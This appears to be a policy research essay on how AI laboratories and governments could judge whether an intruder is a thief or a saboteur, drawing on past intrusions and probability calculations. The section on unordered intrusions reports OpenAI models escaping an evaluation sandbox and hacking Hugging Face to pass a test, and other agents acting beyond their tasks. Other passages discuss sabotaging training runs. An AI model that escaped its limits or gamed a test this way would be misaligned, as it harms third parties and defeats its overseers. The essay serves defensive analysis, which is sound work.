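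A careful saboteur may leave no changes that the laboratory can find. Lohn gives the example of a centrifuge, a physical machine whose altered settings may still go unnoticed. A slightly worse model would be harder to recognise, because nobody knows exactly how good it should have been. Comparing the stored weights with a trusted copy would expose changes made after the copy, but not sabotage that entered earlier through the training data.

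All this evidence concerns what an intruder has done so far. An implant that only copies files can receive new instructions later. Lohn raises the possibility that the intruder has not decided between theft and sabotage and prefers to keep both options open. In that case, even a perfect record of the operation would not show its purpose, because the intruder would not yet have chosen one. How much a piece of evidence should change the victim's mind also depends on how common saboteurs are among the intruders the victim might have found.

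### Three intruders, from most to least ambiguous

Suppose a laboratory is 90 days into a 100-day training run when its staff discover that an outsider has had administrator rights over the training cluster for a month. No large data transfer has taken place, and no job has failed unexpectedly.

A thief would want access to the cluster because the checkpoints are stored there, and would have reason to wait because they improve as training goes on. A saboteur would also have reason to wait, since destroying every checkpoint on day 10 would erase ten days of the laboratory's computation, while destroying them on day 90 would erase ninety. In either case, the intruder would gain control early and then do very little.

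Further investigation might not help much. An intruder who opened the checkpoints could be a thief assessing them or a saboteur learning how to damage them. A crashed job would prove little, because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. Interest in the backups would point towards sabotage, though a thief might also look there for a less closely guarded copy.

The laboratory also has to decide whether it can still trust the training run. An intruder with administrator access could have made small changes to the data or code during the past month. If the staff cannot rule this out, they may return to a checkpoint from before the intrusion and repeat the month's work. An intruder who meant only to steal could therefore cause the loss a saboteur would want. A government assessing its losses might reasonably see little difference between theft and sabotage.

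If laboratory staff find an intruder in the system that stores finished weights, and the intruder's account can read the files and has begun copying them out, theft is by far the best explanation. With only read permission, the intruder cannot corrupt the model, and the laboratory still has its original.

The case is less clear if the account can also write to the weight store, because the intruder could then delete the model that customers use or replace it with an altered one. It is less clear still if the laboratory keeps checkpoints for a current training run in the same place, because losing them would remove its means of recovery. The laboratory could compare the files with trusted copies to find out whether anyone had changed them, which is the most urgent question about what the intruder had already done. In the training cluster, it might have no trusted version of an unfinished run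 to compare. Access to the weight store is therefore less ambiguous than access to the cluster, even when the intruder can write to the store.

In the third case, engineers find an implant in the system that controls a data centre's cooling. Chips that lose cooling have to slow down or stop, and may be damaged. The cooling system contains no model weights, and if it has no connection to the cluster, the intruder cannot be using it to reach them.

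If the implant can change settings and the intruder has taken trouble to keep it there, the most likely purpose is pre-positioning for sabotage, which makes this the least ambiguous of the three. Two other explanations are possible but not very convincing in that case. The intruder may be interested in another company that shares the data centre, or might want the modest information that cooling gives about how hard the chips are working.

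It may also be the most alarming, because even a clear answer would not tell the victim why the other state wanted the option. The implant would look the same whether the state planned to stop a particular training run or wanted to be able to retaliate if someone attacked its own laboratories. The dilemma over sabotage would lead a frightened state to seek that ability to retaliate.

The idea that access for espionage is also enough for an attack fits some targets in the ranking better than others. It fits the training cluster almost perfectly, because an intruder with the administrator access to copy the checkpoints can also destroy them. It fits the weight store only if the intruder can write as well as read. It hardly applies to the cooling controls, where there was little espionage.

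### How AI changes the comparison

Lohn sees two ways AI could make intentions easier to read. First, if AI made the whole operation much faster, a state could wait until it wanted to attack before breaking in. It would have less need to plant destructive tools in advance under the guise of espionage. Spies would still want to stay for long periods, since information is worth collecting continuously.

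AI has already taken over much of the work of hacking. In a 2025 campaign that Anthropic attributed to hackers probably working for the Chinese state, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work without human direction, according to the law and security journal Just Security. This work ranged from studying the targets to stealing data and judging its value, at a peak rate of several operations a second. Despite this speed, only a handful of intrusions succeeded.

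Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because it is good at detection and poor at deception. If this is right, a hurried attack on a closely watched laboratory would often fail, and patient preparation would still be valuable. Lohn is less sure about detection, because defensive AI has historically struggled to keep up as intruders change their methods, and better AI might help intruders pass for genuine users. The record so far probably supports the limited conclusion that AI shortens the work of breaking in but has not given states reliable access to well-defended targets when they want it.

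If that changed, an intruder found in peacetime would be less likely to be a saboteur, because saboteurs would have less reason to be there. A discovered theft would then be somewhat less frightening. But the victim would also lose some of its warning, because, as Lohn points out, preparations inside the target's own network are among the few signs of a coming cyberattack that a defender can observe. A rival that could break in and ruin a training run in a weekend would be frightening whether or not anyone had found its implants. Governments would have to rely more on political signs, such as public threats and troop movements, which AI is unlikely to speed up as much.

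The change would also be uneven, because AI can do little about delays caused by how the target is set up, such as having no internet connection or requiring a person to approve certain actions. Some cooling and power controls are isolated from the internet. States that wanted to be able to disrupt them might still have to get in early, even if they had stopped doing so elsewhere. An implant found in such a system would then be even stronger evidence of planned sabotage than it is today.

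The second possibility Lohn considers is that intruders may leave behind an AI agent. A conventional implant reveals what it can do, but an agent might also reveal what it was instructed to do. Defenders who captured one could question it, or run it in a sealed environment to see under what conditions it would start to cause damage. If it copied weights but never deleted them when given the chance, that would be some evidence that its owner wanted only the weights.

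Lohn is cautious about this, because the owner could update the agent or replace it with a more aggressive one. An agent's restraint would reassure the victim only if such a change were difficult, and Lohn thinks defenders should assume it will usually be trivial. The agent's behavior would be better evidence if it were working in an isolated network with no way to receive new orders. In most cases the method would be more useful for working out the purpose of a past attack than for predicting a future one.

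Captured agents could also mislead the victim. The hackers in the 2025 campaign split their work into separate tasks and persuaded Claude that it was helping to fix security flaws. If a victim had been able to question that agent, it might have sincerely given a completely misleading account of its purpose. A state could also write harmless instructions for the victim to find. And because a capable model needs a lot of computing power, intruders may prefer to run it on their own machines and send only simple commands into the victim's network, which would leave the victim with very little to question. Of Lohn's two possibilities, faster attacks are more likely to change how victims judge intruders, while captured agents seem likely to provide useful evidence only occasionally.

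### Intrusions that nobody ordered

The intruder may also be an AI agent that no government or company told to break in, a possibility that earlier writers on the cybersecurity dilemma had little reason to consider. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get material that would help them pass. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on outside websites, some belonging to US government agencies, with minimal effect.

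Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, compares such models to genies, which grant wishes in ways the wisher did not expect. OpenAI wanted a good score on the test, and stealing the solutions was one way to get it. A developer can forbid that shortcut afterwards, but Schneier argues that instructions in human language always leave something out. If so, intrusions that nobody ordered will probably continue as long as companies give capable agents demanding goals and a route to the internet.

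An intrusion that no one ordered may look to the victim much like any other. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, rather than its moves. Speed might suggest that an AI agent carried out the operation, but it would not show whether anyone had ordered it, because states use AI agents too.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real effects from decoys. They established that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials (the keys and passwords that open other systems), and they found no tampering with the company's public models. Even with these good records, they did not know whose agents were responsible, and Booth reports that they had gone to the police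 before finding out. OpenAI disclosed its part five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

Two American companies could settle the matter by talking to each other, but that would be harder if agents from an American laboratory had entered a Chinese one, or the reverse. The agents' home government could truthfully deny having ordered the intrusion, but a guilty government would issue the same denial. The best evidence would be the laboratory's own records of what it had asked its agents to do, and the victim would have to trust a company from a rival country to supply them honestly. Those records may also be poor. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not by default monitor the system where it ran models under evaluation. Anthropic had a similar gap in monitoring when one of its agents deleted computing jobs on a sensitive cluster.

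An agent acting without orders could explain a few days of fast, wide-ranging activity that ended with the theft of something odd, such as the answers to a test, or damage that served no obvious purpose. It is a much less plausible explanation for an implant that has sat quietly in a data centre's cooling controls for months, because an agent trying to finish a task has little reason to wait.

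## Past intrusions whose purpose was misread or disputed

Governments have been judging what intruders wanted since at least the 1990s. In a few well-known cases, enough information is public to compare governments' first judgements with what came out later. None of the victims was an AI laboratory, but officials faced the same problem of inferring what intruders intended from the access they had gained.

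### Solar Sunrise

In early February 1998, US defence officials noticed that break-ins to military computers were becoming more frequent and more systematic. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) reports that the pattern looked as if it could be the early stage of an attack. Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI centre responsible for protecting infrastructure, reports in *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment, October 1999* (Vatis, 1999) that the intruders eventually entered more than 500 systems, at least 200 of them unclassified military ones.

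Many officials suspected Iraq. The United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf to support weapons inspections, and investigators had traced the intruders through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. The National Security Archive (2023) notes that this provider was one of the only internet gateways into Iraq. The targets also worried officials because they included the logistics and administrative systems that the military needed to deploy its forces.

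The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California, guided by a slightly older one in Israel. One of the Californians said he had done it for the power.

Solar Sunrise is the clearest false alarm among these cases, but officials were never certain that Iraq was responsible. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told Kozaryn that after about a week they were convinced the intruders were "probably hackers", though they could not be sure because of the overseas link. The department still set up a crisis team and worked round the clock. Confirmation took about three weeks and came from finding the culprits. Until then, the evidence for Iraq was coincidental timing and a relay that anyone could have used. Vatis concluded that investigators should not make assumptions before they have enough facts.

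### Moonlight Maze

Buchanan pairs Solar Sunrise with Moonlight Maze, a long series of intrusions into American military, research and university networks in the late 1990s. Newsweek's *'We're In The Middle Of A Cyerwar'* reports that defenders spotted one wave almost immediately and traced it to Russia, but that the intruders then developed tools that let them enter undetected.

Pentagon officials told the magazine flatly that this was a Russian intelligence effort to get American technology. They had good reason to think so. The intruders were taking large amounts of technical data, and Chalmers reports that the intrusions appeared to come from the Russian Academy of Sciences and happened only during Moscow's business hours. Russia's foreign intelligence service denied any knowledge of them.

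The literature on misreading discusses the case because of a remark by Hamre, "We're in the middle of a cyberwar." In the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Buchanan calls him Paul Hamre and says he was warning Congress. Newsweek reported that Hamre had briefed congressional committees but made this remark to colleagues. He seems to have favoured the phrase, since Randle (1999) reported for Voice of America that he had spoken of a cyber war at least twice that year.

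Buchanan uses Hamre's remark to show that victims often think about espionage in military terms, and it supports that point. It is poor evidence that anyone mistook the purpose of Moonlight Maze, because Hamre's department was calling the operation espionage at the time.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. The intruders had routed some of their traffic through a hacked server in Britain, whose administrator worked with the police and the FBI to record everything they did. Nearly two decades later, researchers found that he had kept the machine. Securelist's *Penquin’s Moonlit Maze* reports that the server's records cover about six months and show the intruders logging in by hand and leaving instructions about what to collect and where to send it. The records cover only part of the campaign, and the researchers consider its link to Turla, a Russian-speaking group active today, circumstantial.

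Officials were much less sure where the intruders still had access. Officials had last seen them on 14 May 1999, and months later could not say whether the intruders had given up or were hiding better.

### SolarWinds

In December 2020, American companies and agencies discovered that intruders had tampered with Orion, SolarWinds's network management product. About 18,000 customers had downloaded the corrupted update, but the intruders went further into the networks of only a small share of them. By February 2021, the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among those, according to HSToday's *Neuberger*.

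Some politicians immediately described the intrusion in terms of war. Senator Dick Durbin called it "virtually a declaration of war", but Air Force Times' *No. 2 Senate Democrat* (2020) reports that he said a day later that he did not want all-out war. Senator Mitt Romney compared it to Russian bombers flying undetected over the whole country. Washington Examiner's *Romney likens hack to ‘Russian bombers flying undetected’ over US mainland* shows that he meant the bombers had dropped nothing but could have. Tom Mahnken, a former Pentagon official, replied in Breaking Defense's *Calling SolarWinds Hack Act of War Just Makes It Worse* (2020) that this was a classic intelligence-gathering operation.

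The agencies agreed with Mahnken. About three weeks after ordering federal bodies to disconnect the software, they said in CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021) that they believed the operation was an intelligence-gathering effort. They gave no reasons, but experts outside government did. In a collection of responses published by the Aspen Institute, Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, and Jamil Jaffer noted that the intruders had exploited only a few hundred of their 18,000 potential victims and were not known to have destroyed any data or systems.

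The intrusion still caused alarm after its purpose was known. Alexander and Jaffer also warned that the access gave Russia the option to destroy or disrupt systems across much of the government. Herbert Lin added that some organisations used Orion to manage networks that support power and environmental controls in buildings, and that probably nobody knew everything the intruders could reach.

In April 2021 the US government formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service as the perpetrator and again called the campaign espionage. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), a reporter asked why the campaign deserved such a strong response when the United States and its allies spy in the same way. An official answered that an intruder can go from espionage to disruption "at the blink of an eye", faster than a defender can move, and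 cited Russia's record of reckless behaviour. According to the accompanying White House fact sheet, *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), Russia could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 systems.

American officials therefore identified the purpose quickly and, as far as anyone knows, correctly, but they still treated the access as a threat. This supports the cybersecurity dilemma better than either case from the 1990s does. It also suggests that proving an intruder is only a thief might calm a victim less than one would hope.

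### The Ukrainian power grid and Kyivstar

On 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company watched intruders move the cursors on their screens and switch off substations. The intruders attacked three companies within about half an hour and cut power to roughly 225,000 customers for several hours.

E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) estimates that the intruders had been inside the power companies' networks for six months or more before the attack. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the likely first access in May 2014, 575 days before the damage. The earlier date is less certain because it assumes that deceptive emails sent in 2014 were the start of the same operation. One of the companies had received such an email in a campaign aimed at the state railway administration. If the intruders got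 in that way, they may not have been targeting the power grid at first.

A defender who found the intruders in the networks of three Ukrainian power companies in the summer of 2015, months before the December outage, could easily have taken them for spies. All three companies were infected with BlackEnergy, malware that security researchers already knew from espionage against Ukrainian state organisations, according to *BlackEnergy* (2016), a Virus Bulletin conference paper. E-ISAC and SANS found that BlackEnergy could not have caused the outage. The intruders caused it by operating the companies' own control software, much as an employee would. A defender who examined BlackEnergy would have learned very little about the coming attack.

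Idaho National Laboratory identified 48 signs that the intruders left before the attack and judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 34 of them. Acting on the early signs could have stopped the operation. But many of the signs, such as suspicious attachments, would have revealed an intruder without revealing the purpose. Intruders had sent similar attachments to many other Ukrainian organisations that did not lose power.

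The outage made the purpose obvious, and Ukrainian officials soon blamed Russia's security services. An American team later interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations and concluded that outside attackers had caused the outages. However, ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial systems, acknowledged that the investigators could not independently review the technical evidence.

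Hackers took down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, on 12 December 2023, wiping thousands of virtual servers and computers. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters the following month that they had been in its systems since at least May and had probably had full access since November. Vitiuk said the same access would have let them steal personal data, locate phones and intercept text messages. Those capabilities alone would have given a country at war with Ukraine enough reason to break in. Kyivstar said it had found no leak of customer data.

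In both cases the intruders spent at least half a year in the network before doing any damage. But Russia was already fighting Ukraine, openly in 2023 and less openly in 2015, so a Ukrainian defender had more reason to expect sabotage than an American or Chinese one would in peacetime. *The Case for a Dangerous AI* (Cablepull, 2026), an essay arguing for stronger defensive AI, treats Kyivstar as demonstrating what the Chinese group Volt Typhoon is preparing to do in the United States. Kyivstar does show that quiet access can become an attack, but what Russia did in wartime is weak evidence of what China intends.

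### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the most important case in which officials inferred an intent to sabotage before any damage occurred. When Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023, it said the group typically focused on espionage, but assessed with moderate confidence that the current campaign was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. On 7 February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI said they had found the group in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and assessed with high confidence that it was pre-positioning itself to disrupt them.

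The agencies gave two main reasons. The group's choice of targets did not fit traditional espionage, and after obtaining working accounts it did very little except explore the network and make sure it could return. In some places it had kept its access for at least five years. The agencies also warned that the intruders might be able to interfere with energy and water controls, or with the heating and cooling of server rooms.

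This inference is reasonable, and the two reasons together support it better than either would alone. It does not show whether China wanted the option to strike first or to retaliate, and an implant in a data centre's cooling controls would leave the same uncertainty.

China denies responsibility for the Volt Typhoon intrusions. In April 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies had invented the link to the Chinese state. A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024 had connected the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as a tacit admission, though the remarks were apparently indirect. If the report is accurate, the remarks are unusually good evidence because they came from the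 intruder's side. In July 2025 an NSA official, Kristina Walter, said the campaign had failed in its aim of staying hidden for a long time.

American officials treated Salt Typhoon, another group they link to China, as spies. It broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said it had stolen customers' call records, listened to the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A spy agency would want all of this. China has denied involvement in this case too.

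Both groups targeted telecommunications companies, so the agencies cannot have distinguished them by type of target. They seem to have relied more on what each group did once inside. Salt Typhoon took information of obvious value, while Volt Typhoon mostly kept its access and waited. An intruder with deep access to a telephone network could probably also disrupt it, so "espionage" describes only what Salt Typhoon is known to have done.

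### China's National Time Service Center

Chinese officials reason similarly about American intrusions. On 19 October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which generates the country's standard time. Communications, finance, power and transport depend on its signals.

According to the ministry, the operation began in March 2022, when intruders used a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service to steal data from employees' phones. They later used stolen credentials to enter the centre's computers, and between August 2023 and June 2024 they used 42 specialised hacking tools against its internal network. The ministry said they also tried to reach the high-precision timing system to prepare a way to disable it.

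The ministry accused the NSA of both theft and pre-positioning. It based the attribution partly on the tools used and the hours of the activity, which fell mostly late at night in Beijing. Investigators of Moonlight Maze similarly relied on Moscow's business hours. The ministry's evidence for pre-positioning was apparently the intruders' attempt to move towards the timing system. That suggests pre-positioning, but a spy exploring the network might have done the same. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the operation, and no independent investigator appears to have established what the intruders wanted.

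Even if parts of the accusation are wrong, it shows that Beijing, at least in public, interprets movement towards a vital system as preparation for sabotage, as Washington did with Volt Typhoon. Each government rejects that interpretation of its own alleged operations or declines to discuss them. Chinese officials would probably be at least as alarmed to find American intruders in a major AI computing centre.

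Chinese claims about AI companies have so far been less specific. In January 2025, when the online services of the AI company DeepSeek were under attack, Chinese security researchers and state media traced floods of traffic and password guessing to internet addresses in the United States. Anyone can route such attacks through American machines, so the addresses are weak evidence of who was responsible, as Solar Sunrise showed.

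### How often and how fast purpose becomes clear

| Case | Time until officials had a firm view of purpose | What the view rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise | About three weeks | Finding the intruders |
| Moonlight Maze | Months | What they took, and signs of a Russian origin |
| SolarWinds | About three weeks from disclosure | Selective theft and no known damage |
| Ukrainian grid | Only once the damage began | The damage |
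| Kyivstar | Only once the damage began | The damage |
| Volt Typhoon | About nine months from public exposure | Choice of targets and quiet behaviour |
| Salt Typhoon | Weeks from the first press reports | What they took |
| Time Service Center | Announced more than a year after the last alleged activity | Movement towards the timing system |

Officials reached a view in every case, but outsiders can be nearly certain of the purpose in only three. In Solar Sunrise the police found the intruders, and in the two Ukrainian attacks the damage made the purpose clear. In the other cases, "what was learned later" is mostly the original inference held with more confidence, and it may never be much more than that because intelligence services do not publish their orders.

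These cases also involve less outright misreading than the literature implies. Officials never firmly concluded in any of them that an attack was under way and then discovered that it was espionage. They came closest in Solar Sunrise, and even there they doubted the Iraqi explanation within a week. Finding a quiet intruder and assuming that it only wants information may be the more harmful error.

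Three weeks is quick for an investigation, but a laboratory with only days left in a training run would need an answer sooner. The evidence that helped identify the intruders' purpose in these cases would also be less useful at a laboratory, which attracts both thieves and saboteurs and may catch an intruder before any copying begins.

These cases are not a sound basis for estimating a rate, such as two attacks in eight intrusions. Blackouts and dead phone networks are obvious, while most successful spying probably never comes to light, so damaging intrusions are overrepresented in the record. Pre-positioning may be undercounted, because an intruder who prepares to disrupt a system but never does so can be mistaken for a spy or go unnoticed. Governments also choose which intrusions to reveal, and they have more reason to publicise a rival's preparations for sabotage than an episode they misjudged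 themselves. A laboratory that finds an intruder can use these cases to decide which evidence to look for, but not to estimate how likely that intruder is to be a saboteur.

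## How a detected model theft could become a crisis

Governments regularly catch foreign spies without coming close to war. The theft of an AI model could be an exception if the victim's leaders thought that the stakes were high, that they had little time to respond and that fighting had become more likely. Scholars of international relations call such a situation a crisis.

### Why most espionage never becomes a crisis

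The standard definition of a crisis comes from the International Crisis Behavior Project, which has catalogued crises from the end of 1918 onwards. Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, explain that a state is in a crisis when its highest leaders perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond and a heightened probability of military hostilities. These are all beliefs, so a state can be in a crisis even if its leaders are wrong to expect an attack. The project counted 1,052 such crises up to 2015.

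Espionage usually meets none of these conditions. Losing a secret seldom threatens a state's basic values. The victim typically finds out after the information is gone, so it faces no deadline. Governments know they spy on each other constantly, so catching a spy does little to change their expectation of war. After the SolarWinds hack was discovered, the United States took about four months to formally blame Russia and impose sanctions, which suggests officials did not feel they were running out of time.

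Iakhnis and James also compiled a list of 86 *near crises*, in which leaders saw a threat and a time limit but did not think fighting had become more likely. The list includes the Soviet downing of an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960 and the collision of an American surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island in April 2001, which killed the Chinese pilot. If spying incidents this violent fell short of a full crisis, copying some files would normally fall well short of one.

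Another entry that remained a near crisis, the Toshiba affair of 1986 to 1988, is closer to model theft. The United States learned that a Japanese company had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. A rival had gained a military advantage from a private company's technology, and the United States could not make it give the technology back.

The list also suggests how near crises differ from crises. A violent act triggered 22% of near crises but 46% of crises. About a third of near crises arose within a long-running conflict, compared with 58% of crises. Theft from a computer network is not violent, which makes it look more like a near crisis, but it may look less like one if the rivalry between the United States and China counts as a long-running conflict. Iakhnis and James call their results suggestive and acknowledge that quiet near crises are easy to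 miss, so the figures cannot be used to estimate the odds that a particular theft would escalate.

### What could make model theft different

The most important difference is that some officials and researchers believe a lead in AI could be decisive. Barnett and Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, and that others might therefore take substantial action to interfere with its development. Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that a nation may suddenly be able to use machine intelligence on a massive scale for strategic advantage.

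The Los Alamos paper also reports no known case, as of November 2025, of AI producing a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but it cautions that a country that made one would keep it secret. The NSA's December 2026 warning about encryption has since given officials a more concrete reason to worry. Faisal reports that, according to the agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. A thief who found discoveries in a laboratory's files that made it possible to break the encryption could start reading that information.

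Even so, a stolen model can at best bring the thief level with the victim on the day of the theft. If the victim has more compute and better researchers, it will soon pull ahead again. To get ahead and stay ahead, the thief would have to improve the model faster than the victim does or slow the victim down. A government that believes AI will be decisive therefore has reason to fear sabotage more than theft, and to look for signs of sabotage in any theft it discovers.

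The same belief gives the victim a deadline, because the thief needs some time to get the stolen model running well and the victim has to act before then to prevent it. The victim may face a second deadline if one of its own training runs is due to finish within days and an intruder might still be able to ruin it. Most espionage cases involve neither deadline.

The victim also has to decide before it knows how far the intruder reached. Finding out can be slow even when the responsible party helps. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported that OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility but was still investigating. A laboratory would not get that help from a foreign intelligence service.

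The victim is a private company, which has the network logs and understands which systems matter. Its government may have intelligence about what the thief's leaders want, perhaps from sources it will not reveal to the company. Each might need the other's information to judge the intruder's purpose.

A company may also play down a theft to reassure customers and investors, or exaggerate the attacker's skill to excuse its own security failures. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's announcement, the FBI declined to comment while others called for more transparency. A foreign government would have found it even harder to work out what Washington knew.

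AI companies and government are more closely connected than they used to be. Constantin notes that OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, and that Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. People like these know whom to call, which could save days, but officials would still need a way to check a laboratory's account of what happened. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more on security and should be required to.

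### From a suspicious sign to a decision

A simple calculation shows how a victim might reason from a suspicious sign to a drastic response. The numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the true rates.

Suppose a laboratory catches an intruder copying a model and initially estimates a 10% chance that the intruder is also pre-positioning for sabotage. It then finds a sign, such as unusual interest in how it would restore its backups, that is three times as likely if the intruder is pre-positioning as it is if the intruder only wants to steal.

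If 10 out of 100 such intrusions involve pre-positioning, the other 90 are purely theft. If the sign appears in 60% of the pre-positioning cases and 20% of the theft-only cases, the laboratory will see it 6 times with pre-positioning and 18 times without. So when it sees the sign, the chance of pre-positioning is 6 in 24, or 25%. That is more than double the initial 10%, but theft alone is still three times as likely.

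The result depends heavily on the starting estimate:

| Chance of pre-positioning before the sign | After the sign |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 56% |

Analysts cannot reliably use past intrusions to choose between these rows. Two honest analysts could look at the same logs and reach very different conclusions because one was already more suspicious of the rival.

A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability of sabotage from 25% to 50%, but only if the two signs were independent, and often they are not. An intruder who steals an administrator's password can both alter files and access the backups, so a defender who counts these abilities as separate evidence of sabotage will overestimate its probability.

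Whether to act depends on the stakes as well as the probability of sabotage. If an action would fully prevent the sabotage, it is worth taking when that probability exceeds the loss from acting divided by the loss from sabotage. The threshold is 20% if the loss from sabotage is five times the loss from acting, and 5% if it is twenty times.

With a threshold of 20%, the suspicious sign changes what the laboratory should do, from nothing at 10% to acting at 25%. With a threshold of 5%, it should act at 10%, before finding any sign at all. To justify not acting, it would then need evidence about twice as likely to come from a mere thief as from a saboteur, or more than six times as likely after the suspicious sign. By lowering the threshold, a belief that AI is decisive can do more to produce a drastic response than anything investigators find in the network.

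This could also make a company and its government disagree about whether to halt a training run. The company might value its own losses from sabotage at five times the cost of halting, while the government, concerned with national power, might value the losses at twenty times that cost. If both put the chance of sabotage at 10%, the company would want to continue and the government would want it to stop, even though they agreed on all the facts.

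### Protection and retaliation

Some responses are justified at a much lower probability of harm than others. Changing passwords, closing an intruder's accounts and moving spare checkpoints somewhere safe cause little disruption compared with losing a training run. If losing the run would be a hundred times as harmful as that disruption, these steps are worth taking whenever they have more than a 1% chance of preventing the loss. The laboratory should take them without waiting to find out what the intruder wanted.

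Retaliation brings the victim greater losses, and much greater ones if it has misjudged the intruder. Suppose an attack on the thief's data centres would mean a loss of 1 unit for the victim but avert a loss of 5 if the intruder planned sabotage. With no other losses, the attack would be worthwhile if the chance of planned sabotage were above 20%. If attacking an intruder who never planned sabotage would also start a conflict in which the victim loses a further 5 units, that threshold rises to 60%.

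Even this is probably too generous to retaliation, because attacking a data centre in another country does not remove an implant from one's own. If the attack averted only a fifth of the loss, it would not be worthwhile even if the victim were certain that the intruder planned sabotage. Retaliation is therefore generally a poor defence against sabotage, whereas protection is a good one.

However, protection cannot undo a theft that has already happened. A victim who fears what the thief will do with the copied model may see an attack on the thief's compute as the only remedy left. The victim may also want to punish the theft to deter the next one. Both motives would remain even if the victim had proof that the intruder was only stealing the model and not pre-positioning.

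The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. Another day of investigation might settle the matter, but it would give a saboteur another day to work. This is another reason to take the steps with little downside immediately. Once the intruder has lost access and the checkpoints are safe, the victim can wait for better evidence before doing anything drastic.

### What a thief wants after the theft

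Nobody appears to have studied how a successful theft changes the thief's interest in sabotage, so the argument below is based on reasoning about incentives rather than on research findings.

A thief has some reasons to sabotage the victim after stealing its model. Once the thief has its own copy, it can ruin the victim's work without losing the model. A thief with fewer chips than the victim would be most tempted, since it would expect the victim to pull ahead again.

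On the other hand, a model goes out of date within months, so a thief who expects to come back for the next one needs the victim to keep training. Sabotage would destroy this source of free research. It would also reveal the thief and so probably end their access.

The thief also has more to lose than before. Its data centres now run a model it could not have built, and they would be an obvious target for retaliation. A thief that feared losing the model would have reason to keep quiet.

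Which motive prevails probably depends on whether the thief thinks it will need to steal again. It could decide that it won't if the stolen model becomes good enough at AI research for the thief to continue on its own, or if the victim discovers the theft and closes the route. Evicting the thief is still the right response, but it removes one of the thief's reasons for restraint. If the thief has a second way in that the victim has missed, that access becomes more dangerous after the eviction.

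The way a model is stolen can hint at whether the thief also plans to sabotage the laboratory. A thief who copies slowly and tries to stay hidden probably hopes to return, and so has a reason to leave the laboratory working. One who copies everything in a few hours, knowing that alarms will go off, may value the copy more than any future access. That thief may be planning sabotage, or may only have been in a hurry.

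### A worked scenario

Suppose a Chinese intelligence service has copied a late checkpoint from an American laboratory but has no plan to damage anything. The same could happen with the countries reversed.

Monitoring software flags a large outbound data transfer. The laboratory finds that the account used could change files as well as read them, and that the intruder had read documents about backups. Its security team estimates a 25% chance that the intruder was preparing for later sabotage (pre-positioning) and tells the government.

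*Eviction.* The laboratory closes the intruder's accounts, changes its passwords and cuts several connections to the outside. The thief expected to be shut out sooner or later, but it can no longer see what the Americans do next.

Engineers pause the current training run and compare its checkpoints with older copies to check for damage. The thief may learn only that a large cluster has stopped its usual work, and could either guess the reason or suspect that the American government has taken over the chips for another use, such as running the best existing model as a hacking tool.

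*Counter-intrusion.* American intelligence officers enter the networks of the Chinese laboratory that they think received the copy, to find out whether the model is running and whether anyone has orders to sabotage American data centres. Buchanan described this kind of defensive intrusion. When the Chinese side discovers it, they see foreign operatives with access to their most valuable model and the machines that run it. Officers who can find the copy may also be able to delete it.

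Washington privately warns Beijing that it will treat any damage to American AI data centres as an attack on the United States, hoping to deter sabotage. But the Chinese leaders know of no plan for sabotage, so the warning may puzzle them. They could conclude that the Americans are preparing an excuse to strike first.

The thief can do the same calculation as the victim. Suppose it initially sees a 10% chance of an American attack on its own laboratories. Suppose also that eviction is equally likely whether or not an attack is coming, but that if one is coming, a halt is one and a half times as likely, a threat twice as likely and a counter-intrusion three times as likely.

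| American step | What it is for | What the thief may fear | Thief's estimate of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction | Ending the intruder's access | Little, apart from losing sight of the laboratory | 10% |
| Halted training | Checking for damage | Chips moved to military use | 14% |
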